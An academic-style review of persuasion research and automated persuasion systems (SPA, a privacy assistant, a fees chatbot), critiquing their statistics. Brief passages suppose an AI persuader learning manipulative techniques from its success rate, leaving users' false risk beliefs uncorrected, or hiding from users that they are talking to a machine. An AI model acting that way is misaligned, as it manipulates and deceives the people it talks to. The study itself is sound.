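Petty and Cacioppo tested this with eighteen short arguments for requiring American students to pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One strong argument cites a five-year study at Duke University, where average grades rose by 31% after it introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. One weak argument is that the exam would make students more anxious. Many studies using these arguments found that the strong ones persuaded highly involved students more than the weak ones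 did.

Petty and Cacioppo's method for deciding which arguments were strong is problematic. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (2003), describes the procedure. One group of readers rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. A second group reads messages built from the high-rated or the low-rated arguments and reports the thoughts they prompt. The arguments count as strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. O'Keefe had objected in a 1990 textbook that finding that careful readers are more persuaded by arguments defined as strong in this way is like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If an experiment failed to find the effect, the researchers could always conclude that the arguments had not really been strong, or that the readers had not really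 been thinking.

This charge of circularity seems right about careful readers, but the model's prediction about uninterested readers can still fail a test, because the pretest doesn't guarantee that the same arguments will stop mattering when readers lose interest. Results from arguments selected this way are poor evidence that good arguments persuade, since they mainly show that what appeals to one group of students also appeals to the next.

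O'Keefe also complains that someone who wants to write a strong argument learns from this research only that it should contain arguments people react well to. More than twenty years later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Algorithms Efficiently Identify Interpretable and Persuasive Message Features?*, still say researchers lack a systematic and efficient way to find the "recipe" for a strong argument.

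The effect is also smaller than the model's prominence might suggest. In 2015, Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, on the model's predictions about argument quality. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed its comparisons of strong and weak arguments. Across 13 results from 1,684 people, the average correlation between getting the strong version and being persuaded was 0.19. Roughly, this means that if one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the strong version would have the more favourable attitude about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if argument strength made no difference.

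O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It runs from −0.08 to 0.44, so most new studies should favour the strong arguments, but a few may favour the weak ones.

### Arguments that are better by an independent standard

Researchers can avoid this circularity by deciding which arguments are good before asking what readers think of them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports an attempt to do this with Petty and Cacioppo's materials. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identified the type of reasoning in each of the eighteen arguments and then asked the critical questions for that type. For the Duke argument, one such question is whether something other than the exam could explain the better grades. The answers were unfavourable for 3% of the questions about the strong arguments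 and 25% of those about the weak ones. So the arguments that students had liked were also better by an outside standard, which makes the older experiments somewhat more informative than the charge of circularity implies.

But the weak arguments gave poorer grounds for thinking that the exam would have the promised effects, and they also promised some effects that students would not want. Either difference could explain the results. Earlier research by Charles Areni and Richard Lutz suggested that it was the second, because their participants noticed that the weak arguments promised less desirable things but not that the reasoning was worse.

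In the 2002 study, the strong and weak versions of the message therefore differed only in their reasoning. Sixty Dutch students read a proposal for an oral final exam that promised the same three benefits in every version: better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the weak version, the university where grades rose had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. A single teacher, instead of the education ministry, vouched for the improvement in teaching, and the evidence on salaries came from one hotel and catering school instead of two universities. Half the students read that the exam would start at their own university the following year, and half that it would start at another university in about ten years.

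The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam. But an experiment with 30 readers of each version would miss an effect of the usual size about two times in three. The thoughts that students listed after reading are more informative. Of the 302 that were favourable or unfavourable to the proposal, only two mentioned any of the flaws. The simplest explanation is that most students did not notice the flaws, although some may have noticed one and not thought it worth writing down.

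Larger experiments have found that readers do respond to the quality of reasoning. Hans Hoeken, Jos Hornikx and their colleagues judge quality by standards from argumentation theory, in which each type of argument has its own critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, one question is whether the expert works in the relevant field. In 2007, Hornikx and Hoeken found that Dutch participants were more persuaded by experts in the relevant field than by other experts, but French participants were not.

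In a later experiment, 237 Americans and 231 Britons judged the probability of claims on which people had no strong view, such as that computer games improve people's sense of direction. The good statistical evidence was a study of 314 people in which 78% had improved, and the poor evidence was a study of 46 people in which 35% had. The good expert was a professor of game research and the poor one a professor of linguistics. Some participants saw each claim without evidence. Compared with this baseline, good evidence raised belief by 0.32 points on a five-point scale and poor evidence by 0.15 points.

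The difference was clear among the British participants, but among the Americans it was too small to rule out chance. The Americans did recognise that the linguist was the wrong expert. They rated the irrelevant professors' expertise at 2.78 out of 5 and the relevant ones' at 3.68. People can recognise a weakness in an argument without giving it much weight. The Argentine students did something similar when they recognised the objection about illegal evidence but still did not accept it.

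Demir and Hornikx pooled the earlier experiments of this kind in 2022. Adding the American and British results gives 26 comparisons from about 5,000 participants in several countries, with an average correlation of 0.20. The statistical uncertainty range is 0.15 to 0.25, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is almost the same as the 0.19 from Carpenter's data, where the circularity problem is more serious.

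The figure of 0.20 could be too low for a real dispute, because the poor arguments in these experiments are not terrible (even the linguist is a professor) and a wider gap in quality might produce a wider gap in belief. It could also be too high, because the researchers chose claims that people had no firm opinion about. They avoided firm opinions because people who hold them tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and a system that argues about abortion or immigration will meet many such users.

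### The message people rate higher and the message that works

Most organisations that test messages ask people from the target audience how convincing each candidate is and choose the one rated highest, rather than grading the reasoning. The usual evidence for this practice is that perceived persuasiveness correlates with actual persuasion. James Dillard, Kirsten Weber and Renata Vail pooled 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. This figure is corrected for measurement error, so the raw correlation was lower. They concluded that the ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

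In 2018, O'Keefe tested whether messages that people rate as more persuasive are actually more effective. He collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had measured both the perceived and the actual persuasiveness of two messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of them, which he reported as not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank in the ratings and their rank in effectiveness was −0.05, or practically zero.

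The two findings can both be true of the same data, although they look contradictory. In an invented example, six smokers each read one of two anti-smoking messages, rate it from 0 to 10, and then rate how much they want to quit on the same scale.

| Smoker | Message | Rating of the message | Wish to quit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 5 |
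| 5 | B | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | B | 8 | 9 |

Across the six smokers, those who rated their message higher generally had a stronger wish to quit (the correlation is 0.83). But message A has a higher average rating than message B (7 against 6), while its readers have a weaker average wish to quit (6 against 7). If there were enough smokers and they were randomly assigned to the messages, B would be the better message, but a campaign that chose by ratings would pick A.

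The correlation among individuals can help predict which people are likely to want to quit, but not which message makes them want to. Adding two points to every rating of message A would widen its lead in the ratings without changing its effect or the correlation within each message's readers. O'Keefe treated such correlations as relevant to choosing between messages in his 2018 review, but later withdrew the point. In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, he describes inferring from individuals to messages as a common mistake across communication research.

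Some of the studies cited in support of argument-strength ratings could not have tested whether higher-rated messages change attitudes more. In one, every participant saw the same materials from an HIV-testing campaign, so there was no second message to compare them with.

O'Keefe suggests that high ratings may go with favourable attitudes because they reflect differences between readers more than differences between messages. For example, a smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an advert convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later, the first is more likely to have quit, even if the advert affected neither of them. There is a good deal of evidence that ratings depend on people's existing attitudes and behaviour. Smokers who had already tried to quit rated anti-smoking adverts more highly, people who had been for an HIV test gave higher ratings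 to messages that recommended one, and people who drank more often thought better of beer adverts.

The 58% figure probably understates the ratings' accuracy a little, because experiments that measure actual persuasion are noisy too. Suppose that one message really is better by a correlation of 0.10, which is typical of the differences in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, and that 100 people read each message. Sampling error alone will make the worse message look better in about 8 experiments out of 100, or about 24 if the real difference is half as large. A perfect pretest would then appear to be right only 92% or 76% of the time. Correcting for this under the same assumptions raises the ratings' accuracy from 58% to about 60% or 65%, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for an important choice.

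### Cappella's reply and the later trials

Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied to O'Keefe in the same year, defending the ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. He had already studied them in anti-smoking adverts. According to a summary of that work by Bigsby, Seitz and Cappella, persuasive messages can change people's intentions to quit beyond what their earlier desire to change would predict, and perceived effectiveness helps identify successful messages.

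The first finding partly counters the idea that ratings only reflect how ready people already are to quit. The second is harder to support from this study because each participant watched four adverts, drawn at random from a hundred, before reporting any intention to quit. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of one advert from that of the other three, or check whether the best-rated adverts had the largest effects.

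Defenders of the ratings have also tried to show that finding a message convincing causes persuasion and isn't merely a sign of it. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), Dillard, Lijiang Shen and Vail examined five data sets, each with between 119 and 237 people. Their analyses consistently favoured the view that a high rating leads to persuasion over the reverse. However, two of the data sets recorded people's answers at a single point in time. Researchers can use such data to test which causal direction fits the correlations better, but they can't observe which change came first, and a third factor, such as readiness to change, may cause both.

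Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, followed 1,128 young people through five rounds of surveys about a national anti-tobacco campaign in the United States. Those who rated the campaign highly in one round were more likely to hold the beliefs it promoted in a later round, and those who held the beliefs were also more likely to rate the campaign highly later. This suggests that influence runs in both directions and that a rating partly reflects persuasion that has already happened.

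A later experiment randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch one of three sets of videos about vaping, once a week for three weeks. Two sets were adverts, one about damage to health and the other about addiction. The third was a control set, with neutral text about topics such as how e-cigarettes are made. A week after the last viewing, the researchers measured how open the adolescents were to vaping, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.18 among those who had watched the adverts and 2.36 in the control group. The adverts had also received higher ratings than the control videos from the start.

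*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites this trial as evidence against the critics. The trial shows that ratings can distinguish a professional anti-vaping advert from a text about manufacturing, but a campaign usually has to choose between two serious candidates. The trial included one such comparison. The adolescents rated the adverts about health higher than those about addiction, yet their openness to vaping at the end was almost the same, at 2.16 and 2.21 respectively. The averages fell in the order that the ratings predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore contributes one inconclusive comparison on O'Keefe's question.

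The vaping study was more informative about which questions to ask. Some ratings concern the message itself, such as whether it is informative or grabs attention, while others concern its effect on the person, such as whether it discourages them from vaping. Ratings of effect differed much more between the adverts and the control videos, and were more closely related to openness to vaping three weeks later. Baig and colleagues (2021) similarly found that smokers' ratings of a message's effect on themselves predicted later attempts to cut down or quit. This may be because such questions measure something closer to persuasion. An adolescent who says that an advert discourages her from vaping is partly reporting her attitude to vaping, so a designer might as well ask about that attitude directly.

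A better way to pretest messages, at little extra cost, is to randomly assign people to different messages and measure their attitudes afterwards. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Designers can therefore learn which of two messages works better without waiting to measure behaviour, such as whether people quit smoking. The finding doesn't mean that a change in attitude will lead to an equally large change in behaviour.

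The distinction matters when reading research on targeted political adverts and on arguments written by computers, because ratings are easy to collect. The microtargeting study, for example, showed people adverts in the format of a Facebook post and measured persuasiveness by asking for agreement on a five-point scale. The "persuasive advantage" in its title is therefore an advantage in perceived persuasiveness, not necessarily in persuasion success.

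### Where good conduct helps and where it may cost something

In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, O'Keefe (2006) reports that arguing well and persuading effectively often call for the same choices. He concludes from his own meta-analyses that persuaders commonly improve their chances when they state their overall position clearly, spell out their evidence and arguments, and refute counterarguments. Each of these also makes the reasoning easier for the audience to check.

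O'Keefe and Hoeken's later review quantifies the effects of several such choices. It covers 30 ways of varying a message, with 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The table gives a selection.

| Choice | Average effect (correlation) | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Including opposing arguments | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Naming the sources of information | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
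| Making a specific recommendation | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Stating the conclusion | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Giving more evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

These numbers measure the difference between two versions of a message, so a small number does not mean that the message had little effect. Two very persuasive versions that work equally well would give zero. The ranges are wide, and all except the last include negative values, so stating the conclusion is a sensible default but does not guarantee success. O'Keefe and Hoeken add that the averages may be too high, since studies with small effects are less likely to reach a meta-analysis.

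The zero for including opposing arguments does not reflect an important difference between messages that raise an objection and refute it and messages that only mention it. O'Keefe's earlier finding in favour of refutation applies to the first kind, and it counts against the advice of Rahwan and colleagues to avoid even objections that a system can answer. The two findings are compatible if refutation mainly helps with people who have already heard the objection, but neither set of experiments tested this directly.

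O'Keefe also describes cases in which good conduct might make a message less persuasive. In one, a surgeon mentions only an operation's survival rate, which leads patients to judge the operation more favourably than the mortality rate does. The obvious remedy is to give both figures, but O'Keefe points out that this may not cancel the effect, since a patient who has heard the mortality rate may be unable to disregard it.

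He is less sure about a choice of wording that seems harmless. A doctor can tell a patient that taking a drug will probably let him play with his grandchildren, or that not taking it might prevent him from doing so. Both statements give much the same reason for taking the drug. But if the wording affects the decision, something other than the argument is influencing people without their knowledge. This worry may matter less in practice than in principle, because O'Keefe and Hoeken put the average difference between the two kinds of wording at 0.02 across 165 studies.

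Honesty about risks could do more to hinder persuasion. There is some evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking and drinking, and that those who think the dangers are greater are less likely to smoke or drink. An accurate correction might therefore lead some people to smoke. A health campaign could benefit from the overestimate without saying anything false, simply by not correcting it. O'Keefe does not settle whether a persuader has a duty to correct it, but he observes that the dilemma comes with the advocate's role, since an advocate starts out believing that he knows what other people should decide, whereas a theorist of argument leaves that open. An automated persuasion system with the goal of reducing smoking is in the advocate's position, and that goal gives it no reason to correct the overestimate.

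Encouragement can also do harm, although here the harm is to other people. If someone wants to exercise but thinks she has no time, it makes sense to persuade her that she can fit it in rather than argue again that exercise is healthy. But a campaign that tells everybody they can fit it in may suggest that people in poor health have only themselves to blame.

The largest average effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review comes from disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique that has little to do with argument. The seller says something mildly confusing, such as giving a price of three dollars as "three hundred pennies", and immediately follows it with a reason to buy, such as that it's a bargain. Adding the confusing phrase had an average effect of 0.29 compared with giving the reason alone, with a likely range of 0.23 to 0.35 in a new study. Strong arguments had an average effect of 0.19 compared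 with weak ones, and that effect was less dependable. Because the two figures come from different kinds of experiment, they don't show that confusion would persuade people better than a good argument about, say, vaccination. But they show that a system that learned only from its success rate could learn to use such techniques.

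## The agent that argued about master's degrees and snacks

In 2016 Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, presented SPA, an early program that chose its arguments for their expected effect on a human listener. It argued with people about master's degrees in one trial and about snacks in another. SPA is designed to raise the listener's opinion of a chosen goal as high as possible by the end of the conversation, whether or not its arguments would win under Dung's theory. Rosenfeld and Kraus reported that it persuaded people significantly more often than a baseline agent did, and no worse than people persuade each other, but the counts they printed support a much weaker conclusion.

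### The arguments people choose to use

A program that plans a conversation has to predict what the other person will say. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) found that formal theory predicts this badly when it is used on the assumption that people put forward arguments that are acceptable in the graph.

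In their first experiment, 64 Americans and 78 Israeli students read six short dialogues and chose what to say next. In one, a woman tells her husband that they should buy an SUV, and he replies that it is too expensive. Participants took the wife's place and had four options:

- The bank offers good car loans.
- The interest on car loans will be high.
- SUVs are very safe.
- The taxes on SUVs are high.

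The argument about interest attacks the argument about loans, and nothing attacks the other three, so the loan argument is the only one rejected under the theory. It was also the most popular, with 37% of the choices. People had some reason to choose it, because the husband had not mentioned interest rates and might never do so. The choice of the tax argument, by about 35%, is harder to explain, because the taxes count against the car that the wife has just proposed. Both popular arguments are directly relevant to the husband's last remark about the price, whereas the safety argument changes the subject.

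Across the six dialogues, people chose an acceptable argument 67.3% of the time, but every dialogue offered more than one acceptable argument. In the SUV example, a random choice would have been acceptable 75% of the time. Predicting which argument a person would choose by picking one of the acceptable ones gave an expected accuracy of 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 43% for always picking the most popular option.

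Rosenfeld and Kraus then studied real conversations, using 64 transcribed telephone calls about capital punishment and trial by jury, and online chats in which 144 students discussed flu vaccination by picking from a list of forty arguments. They drew one large argument graph for each topic. On average, no more than about 35% of speakers used a set of arguments that belonged to any extension of that graph, whichever of three standards the researchers applied. When they redrew the graph for each conversation with only the arguments used in it, the figure rose to between 39% and 50%.

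Many people did not meet even the weakest formal requirement, that a set of arguments be conflict-free. In these conversations, 22% of people used at least two arguments that attacked each other. In the work on SPA, the figures were 33% and 21%. Some of these people may have changed their minds or conceded a point partway through. Others may not have seen a conflict where the researchers did. Either way, a program cannot safely infer that someone who uses one argument rejects every argument that conflicts with it.

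Machine learning predicted people's arguments better. Rosenfeld and Kraus trained models on earlier discussions of the same topic, describing each argument by features such as its strength under a gradual semantics, the balance of its supporters and attackers, and its distance in the graph from the most recent argument. The best models included the argument a person used next among their top three predictions up to 76% of the time. These results supported designing SPA to learn people's likely replies from data.

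### Planning a conversation with someone whose mind is hidden

SPA first estimates the listener's argument graph from past dialogues and people's ratings of the arguments, because it cannot observe which arguments a new listener knows, how strong that person finds them or which ones the person connects. The graph contains attacks and supports, and one of its nodes is the goal, such as doing a master's degree. A gradual semantics turns the estimated strengths into a number for how highly the listener values the goal.

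SPA then predicts the listener's reply to each argument it might use. The reply can raise an objection that lowers the value of the goal, and it also gives SPA information about which of the possible graphs the listener has.

Finally, SPA searches for the sequence of arguments that should leave the listener's valuation of the goal as high as possible, allowing for the replies along the way. Rosenfeld and Kraus treat this as a *partially observable decision process*, a mathematical description of a series of choices made by somebody who cannot see the whole situation. SPA cannot see the listener's graph, just as a card player cannot see the other hands. It gives each possible graph a probability, presents an argument, revises the probabilities after the listener replies, and then chooses the next argument. An argument may be useful because it raises the listener's valuation of the goal at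 once, or because the reply reveals information that helps SPA choose a better argument later.

An example with invented figures shows why looking ahead can help. SPA has time for two arguments. It estimates a 60% chance that the listener is worried about the cost of a master's degree and a 40% chance that the worry is about time.

- Mentioning scholarships gains 10 points if the worry is cost, and otherwise nothing.
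- Mentioning evening classes gains 10 points if the worry is time, and otherwise nothing.
- Saying that the courses are interesting gains only 1 point, but it gets the listener to name the worry, which the other two arguments do not.

A program that looked one step ahead would mention scholarships first, for an expected gain of 6 points, and then evening classes. One of the two arguments would work, for a total of 10 points. A program that looked two steps ahead would mention the interesting courses first, find out what the person was worried about and address it, for a total of 11 points.

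SPA can plan well only if its model of the listener is accurate. It tries to raise a number that it estimates from a graph, and the car battery experiments suggest that people's ratings follow such calculations loosely. If the formula misrepresents how a listener weighs an objection, a longer search will not correct the error.

### Two trials with thirty people each

SPA could not understand free text, so a human operator read what users typed and matched each sentence to an argument in the graph. The trials therefore tested the program's choice of arguments, while a person interpreted the text, which computers of the time did badly. Nobody told the users that they were arguing with a machine. Concealing this had a scientific purpose, since people may respond differently to an argument if they know that a program chose it, but it also deprived users of a fact that many would have wanted to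 know. Some years later, researchers ran a covert experiment with AI persuaders on a public forum.

The first trial measured whether people changed their attitude rating after the conversation. The second measured whether they changed their choice of snack, which is an easy change to make.

| Trial | Changed with SPA | Changed with the baseline agent | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree (attitude rating) | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.33 |
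| Snack (choice) | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.60 |

The p-values come from applying Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to the printed counts. In the first trial, five of the thirty people changed their rating. If those five would have changed it with either agent, randomly dividing the thirty people into two groups of fifteen would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one about 33% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when this figure is below 5%. With one changed rating in the baseline group, SPA would have needed to change the ratings of seven of its fifteen listeners to reach significance.

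The printed data therefore do not support the claim that SPA was significantly more persuasive than the baseline. Pooling the two trials, which is crude because they measured different things, gives 7 of 30 for SPA against 2 of 30 for the baseline, with a p-value of about 0.15. SPA did better in both trials, so the results are mildly encouraging. If the true rates were those of the first trial, 27% and 7%, a study would need roughly sixty people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

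The comparison with human persuaders has the same weakness. When people argued with each other about master's degrees, 15 of 56 changed their rating, almost exactly SPA's rate. But SPA's 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%, so SPA could be much worse or much better than people. Neither comparison included people who heard no arguments.

### A privacy assistant that chooses arguments by personality

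SPA learns about a listener mainly from the conversation. Hadoux and colleagues instead collect information about the user's beliefs and concerns beforehand, and a group in Valencia has tried the same with personality and behaviour on social networks. The Valencia system is meant to dissuade people from publishing posts they may regret, such as a photo that reveals where they are.

The group began with teenagers, reasoning that they are active online and easily persuaded to share personal information. In *Toward the Prevention of Privacy Threats*, Ruiz-Dolz, Alemany and colleagues (2024) studied 186 pupils aged 12 to 15 who spent a month on an educational social network. The pupils imagined being about to publish a post and ranked five arguments against it from most to least persuasive. Each argument's score is the share of its comparisons with the other four that it won.

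| Pattern of argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Posting could have bad consequences for your privacy | 0.61 |
| Experts think posts like this are dangerous | 0.53 |
| A user who made similar posts thinks they can be dangerous | 0.47 |
| Most of your friends would not post this | 0.46 |
| Everyone knows that posting this is a mistake | 0.43 |

These ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, so O'Keefe's doubts about using ratings to choose between messages apply here. The pupils also ranked four topics that an argument could raise. They put what the post revealed first, ahead of the user's privacy settings, the risk that strangers would read the post and the possibility of upsetting other people in it.

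Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues conclude that personality and online behaviour help estimate which arguments a particular user will find persuasive, but their evidence on personality is thin. They correlated five personality traits with the five patterns and four topics in each of seven overlapping groups of pupils, such as boys, girls and a "reserved" cluster. Of the 315 correlations, 16 passed the 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce if personality made no difference.

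*Computational Argumentation for the Automatic Analysis of Argumentative Discourse and Human Persuasion*, a doctoral thesis (Ruiz-Dolz, 2023), describes the full assistant, which uses formal acceptance as a filter. When a user is about to publish a post, the assistant draws up arguments for and against sharing it. It scores each argument by multiplying its support in the network's data by how much the user cares about its topic. The assistant may use only arguments from the side with the larger total score. From these it selects the topic and pattern of argument that it predicts the user will find most persuasive, and retrieves the matching text from a set of 45 ready-made arguments.

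The filter keeps out arguments that make no sense for the post, such as a warning about upsetting a friend when no friend appears in it, but it is otherwise quite loose. Suppose that two arguments against posting score 0.40 and 0.30, and one in favour scores 0.45. The arguments against total 0.70, which beats 0.45, so the assistant may use the 0.30 argument, even though it scores lower than the one in favour. The filter also checks only an argument's topic. The argument's pattern depends on the user's predicted preferences, so a user who seems to be swayed by friends may read that most of them would not post this, and the design includes no step to check whether that is true.

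To predict preferences, Ruiz-Dolz collected rankings from 400 adults, who also took a personality test and answered questions about their online habits. The table compares support vector regression, the standard machine-learning technique he chose for the assistant, with two simple alternatives. The rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the real one.

| Prediction | Arguments in the right position (patterns / topics) | Rank correlation (patterns / topics) |
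|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22% / 23% | −0.02 / 0.04 |
| The most common ranking, for everybody | 20% / 19% | 0.22 / −0.01 |
| Support vector regression | 34% / 38% | 0.10 / 0.09 |

The personalised predictions put more arguments in exactly the right place, but still misplaced most of them. For the patterns of argument, giving everybody the same ranking came closer to the real order overall. All five models Ruiz-Dolz tried performed similarly, which he attributes partly to the small amount of data.

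Ruiz-Dolz then tested the assistant on 50 adults. Thirty received arguments chosen for their profile, and the other twenty received arguments chosen at random. The posts covered six kinds of sensitive content, from medical details to offensive remarks. After reading an argument against a post, participants said whether they would modify it, how convinced they were and whether the argument had influenced them. He reports that the personalised arguments were significantly more persuasive, and that people who changed their decision after reading an argument placed high trust in the system.

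The result suggests that choosing arguments with some care works better than choosing them at random. It is weaker evidence for personalisation. Arguments from consequences were popular with both the teenagers and the adults, so an assistant that used them for everybody might also have beaten random choice. A control group that received the most popular suitable argument would have separated the two explanations. Participants also only said what they would do with a post in an experiment, and they may treat their own posts differently. The thesis criticises the SPA trials for their "very small population", but its own control group had only twenty people, although the trial was larger than either comparison of SPA with the baseline.

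## The chatbot that argued about university fees

The university-fees study by Hadoux and colleagues compared users' changes of mind with the outcome under the formal theory, which neither the SPA trials nor the test of the Valencia assistant did. Its chatbot argued with people in Britain about whether universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. The record of each conversation showed whether the chatbot had won under Dung's theory, and a slider from −3 to 3 measured how far the user had moved. When the chatbot won, users moved towards its position by an average of only 0.18 points.

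Hadoux and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot that models its users' beliefs and concerns persuades them better than one that picks counterarguments at random. They conclude that it does, but their figures show hardly any difference between the two.

### Two graphs and a menu of objections

Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 arguments by hand, drawing on newspaper articles and online forums, and arranged them in two argument graphs. One has 106 arguments around the goal of abolishing the fees, and the other has 119 around the goal of keeping them. Many arguments appear in both graphs, usually defending one graph's goal and attacking the other's. Users first said which side they were on, and the chatbot took the opposite side. About four in five users wanted to abolish the fees, so the chatbot usually argued for keeping them.

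The chatbot stated its goal and showed a list of objections, and users ticked the ones they wanted to raise instead of typing. It then replied with counterarguments, each with its own list of possible objections. Every list also had one option for agreeing with the chatbot's statement and another for disagreeing without finding a suitable objection. This menu format avoids the need to interpret free text, which a human operator did for SPA, but it limits users to objections that the researchers thought of. In about one conversation in six, the user disagreed with something and found no suitable objection.

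The chatbot had to answer every objection in the user's first turn, but after that it could leave some unanswered. In one conversation, the user opened with four objections and the chatbot answered them all. The user then raised eight more, and the chatbot answered four. By the end, five of the user's arguments had no reply. Hadoux and colleagues allowed this because replying to every point can tire the user, and because people don't insist on it in ordinary discussions.

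### Estimating what users believe and care about

To estimate how far users would believe each argument, the researchers divided the 146 arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate the arguments in each group. No group contained two arguments that attacked each other, so people judged each argument separately. The model keeps the spread of the ratings as well as the average. For example, one argument was that everyone should contribute to universities because education is an investment in the whole country's economy. Most people rated their belief in it near the middle, but a smaller number gave extreme ratings, which an average would hide.

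Other participants matched the arguments to concerns from a fixed list, which included student finances, fairness and the economy. A further 110 people ranked the concerns by importance, on average putting education first, student well-being second and government finances last. The chatbot uses these concerns only to choose which argument to present. Unlike the values in Bench-Capon's frameworks, they don't affect the attacks in the graph.

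The 110 people also took a ten-question personality test and gave details such as their age and whether they had children. The researchers used these answers to build a decision tree for each pair of concerns. Each tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions, then gives an estimate of how many people in each group rank one concern above the other.

New users took the same personality test and answered the same background questions. They did not say which concerns mattered to them or which arguments they believed, apart from the goal itself. The estimates of belief came from the crowd as a whole, so the arguments were tailored to each user only through a guess about their concerns, based mostly on their personality and background.

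### Choosing between two replies

The chatbot gives every possible conversation a score, which the researchers call its reward:

reward = concern score × predicted belief in the goal at the end

An example with invented figures shows how this works. The chatbot is defending the fees, and the user's belief in that goal is 0.4, where 0 means certainly false and 1 certainly true. The user objects that graduates leave with massive debts, which the chatbot expects the user to believe to degree 0.7. It has two possible replies:

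- Graduates repay only when they earn enough. This addresses student finances, and its expected belief is 0.7.
- Without fees, people who never went to university would pay more tax. This addresses government finances, and its expected belief is 0.9.

The objection first lowers belief in the goal to 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.12. The reply about repayments then lowers belief in the objection to 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21, so belief in the goal rises to 0.12 + (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.12), or about 0.82. The reply about tax does better on this measure because users are more likely to believe it.

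A reply gets a lower concern score if it passes over something the user cares about more. Suppose 80% of people with this user's profile rank student finances above government finances. The reply about repayments then scores 0.8 and the reply about tax scores 0.2.

| | Reply about repayments | Reply about tax |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the objection after the reply | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Belief in the goal at the end | 0.82 | 0.94 |
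| Concern score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0.65 | 0.19 |

The chatbot chooses the reply about repayments, although it expects the user to find the other one more believable. (One of the paper's own worked examples departs slightly from its printed formula. Following that example would lower both rewards here but lead to the same choice.)

The belief part of the formula is very optimistic. This user doubts the goal at first but firmly believes it after hearing one good reply to one objection. Even a user who started at zero would end at 0.79. Hadoux and colleagues cite the car battery experiment as a reason to expect a defended argument to end up below its initial level, but in this example their formula raises it far above that level. Although they dropped Dung's rules of acceptance, they still assume in their score that somebody who hears a believable answer to an objection will be persuaded.

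Like SPA, the chatbot looks several turns ahead, but there are far too many possible conversations to score them all. It samples them with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. For each turn, it simulates 1,000 conversations from the current point to the end, computes the reward for each, and gradually focuses on the replies that have led to high rewards. The simulated user draws beliefs at random from the crowd's ratings, favours objections about important concerns, and sometimes withholds an objection. The chatbot then gives the reply that did best in the simulations. Real users waited between half a second and five seconds for each reply.

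### What happened when the chatbot won

The trial produced usable data from 126 people who used the tailored chatbot and 119 who used the random one. Both chatbots had the same graphs and menus. Before and after the conversation, users set a slider to show how strongly they supported or opposed abolishing the fees, and could not choose zero.

Hadoux and colleagues call a conversation *complete* if the chatbot countered all the user's arguments and the user never chose the option of disagreeing without a suitable objection. In a complete conversation, the chatbot's arguments form the grounded extension of the graph the two sides built, so the chatbot wins under Dung's theory. In the table, a positive change is a move towards the chatbot's position.

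| Conversations | Users | Average change | Moved towards the chatbot | No change | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, complete | 104 | 0.165 | 55.8% | 6.7% | 37.5% |
| Tailored, incomplete | 22 | 0.152 | 31.8% | 9.1% | 59.1% |
| Random, complete | 77 | 0.203 | 49.4% | 14.3% | 36.4% |
| Random, incomplete | 42 | 0.022 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 38.1% |
| Tailored, all | 126 | 0.162 | 51.6% | 7.1% | 41.3% |
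| Random, all | 119 | 0.139 | 48.7% | 14.3% | 37.0% |

The formal verdict is the same in all 181 complete conversations, but in 67 of them the user moved away from the winning side. Many of these movements probably mean little, because the slider recorded hundredths of a point and few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Large changes were much rarer, with only 14 of the 181 users moving towards the chatbot by a full point or more.

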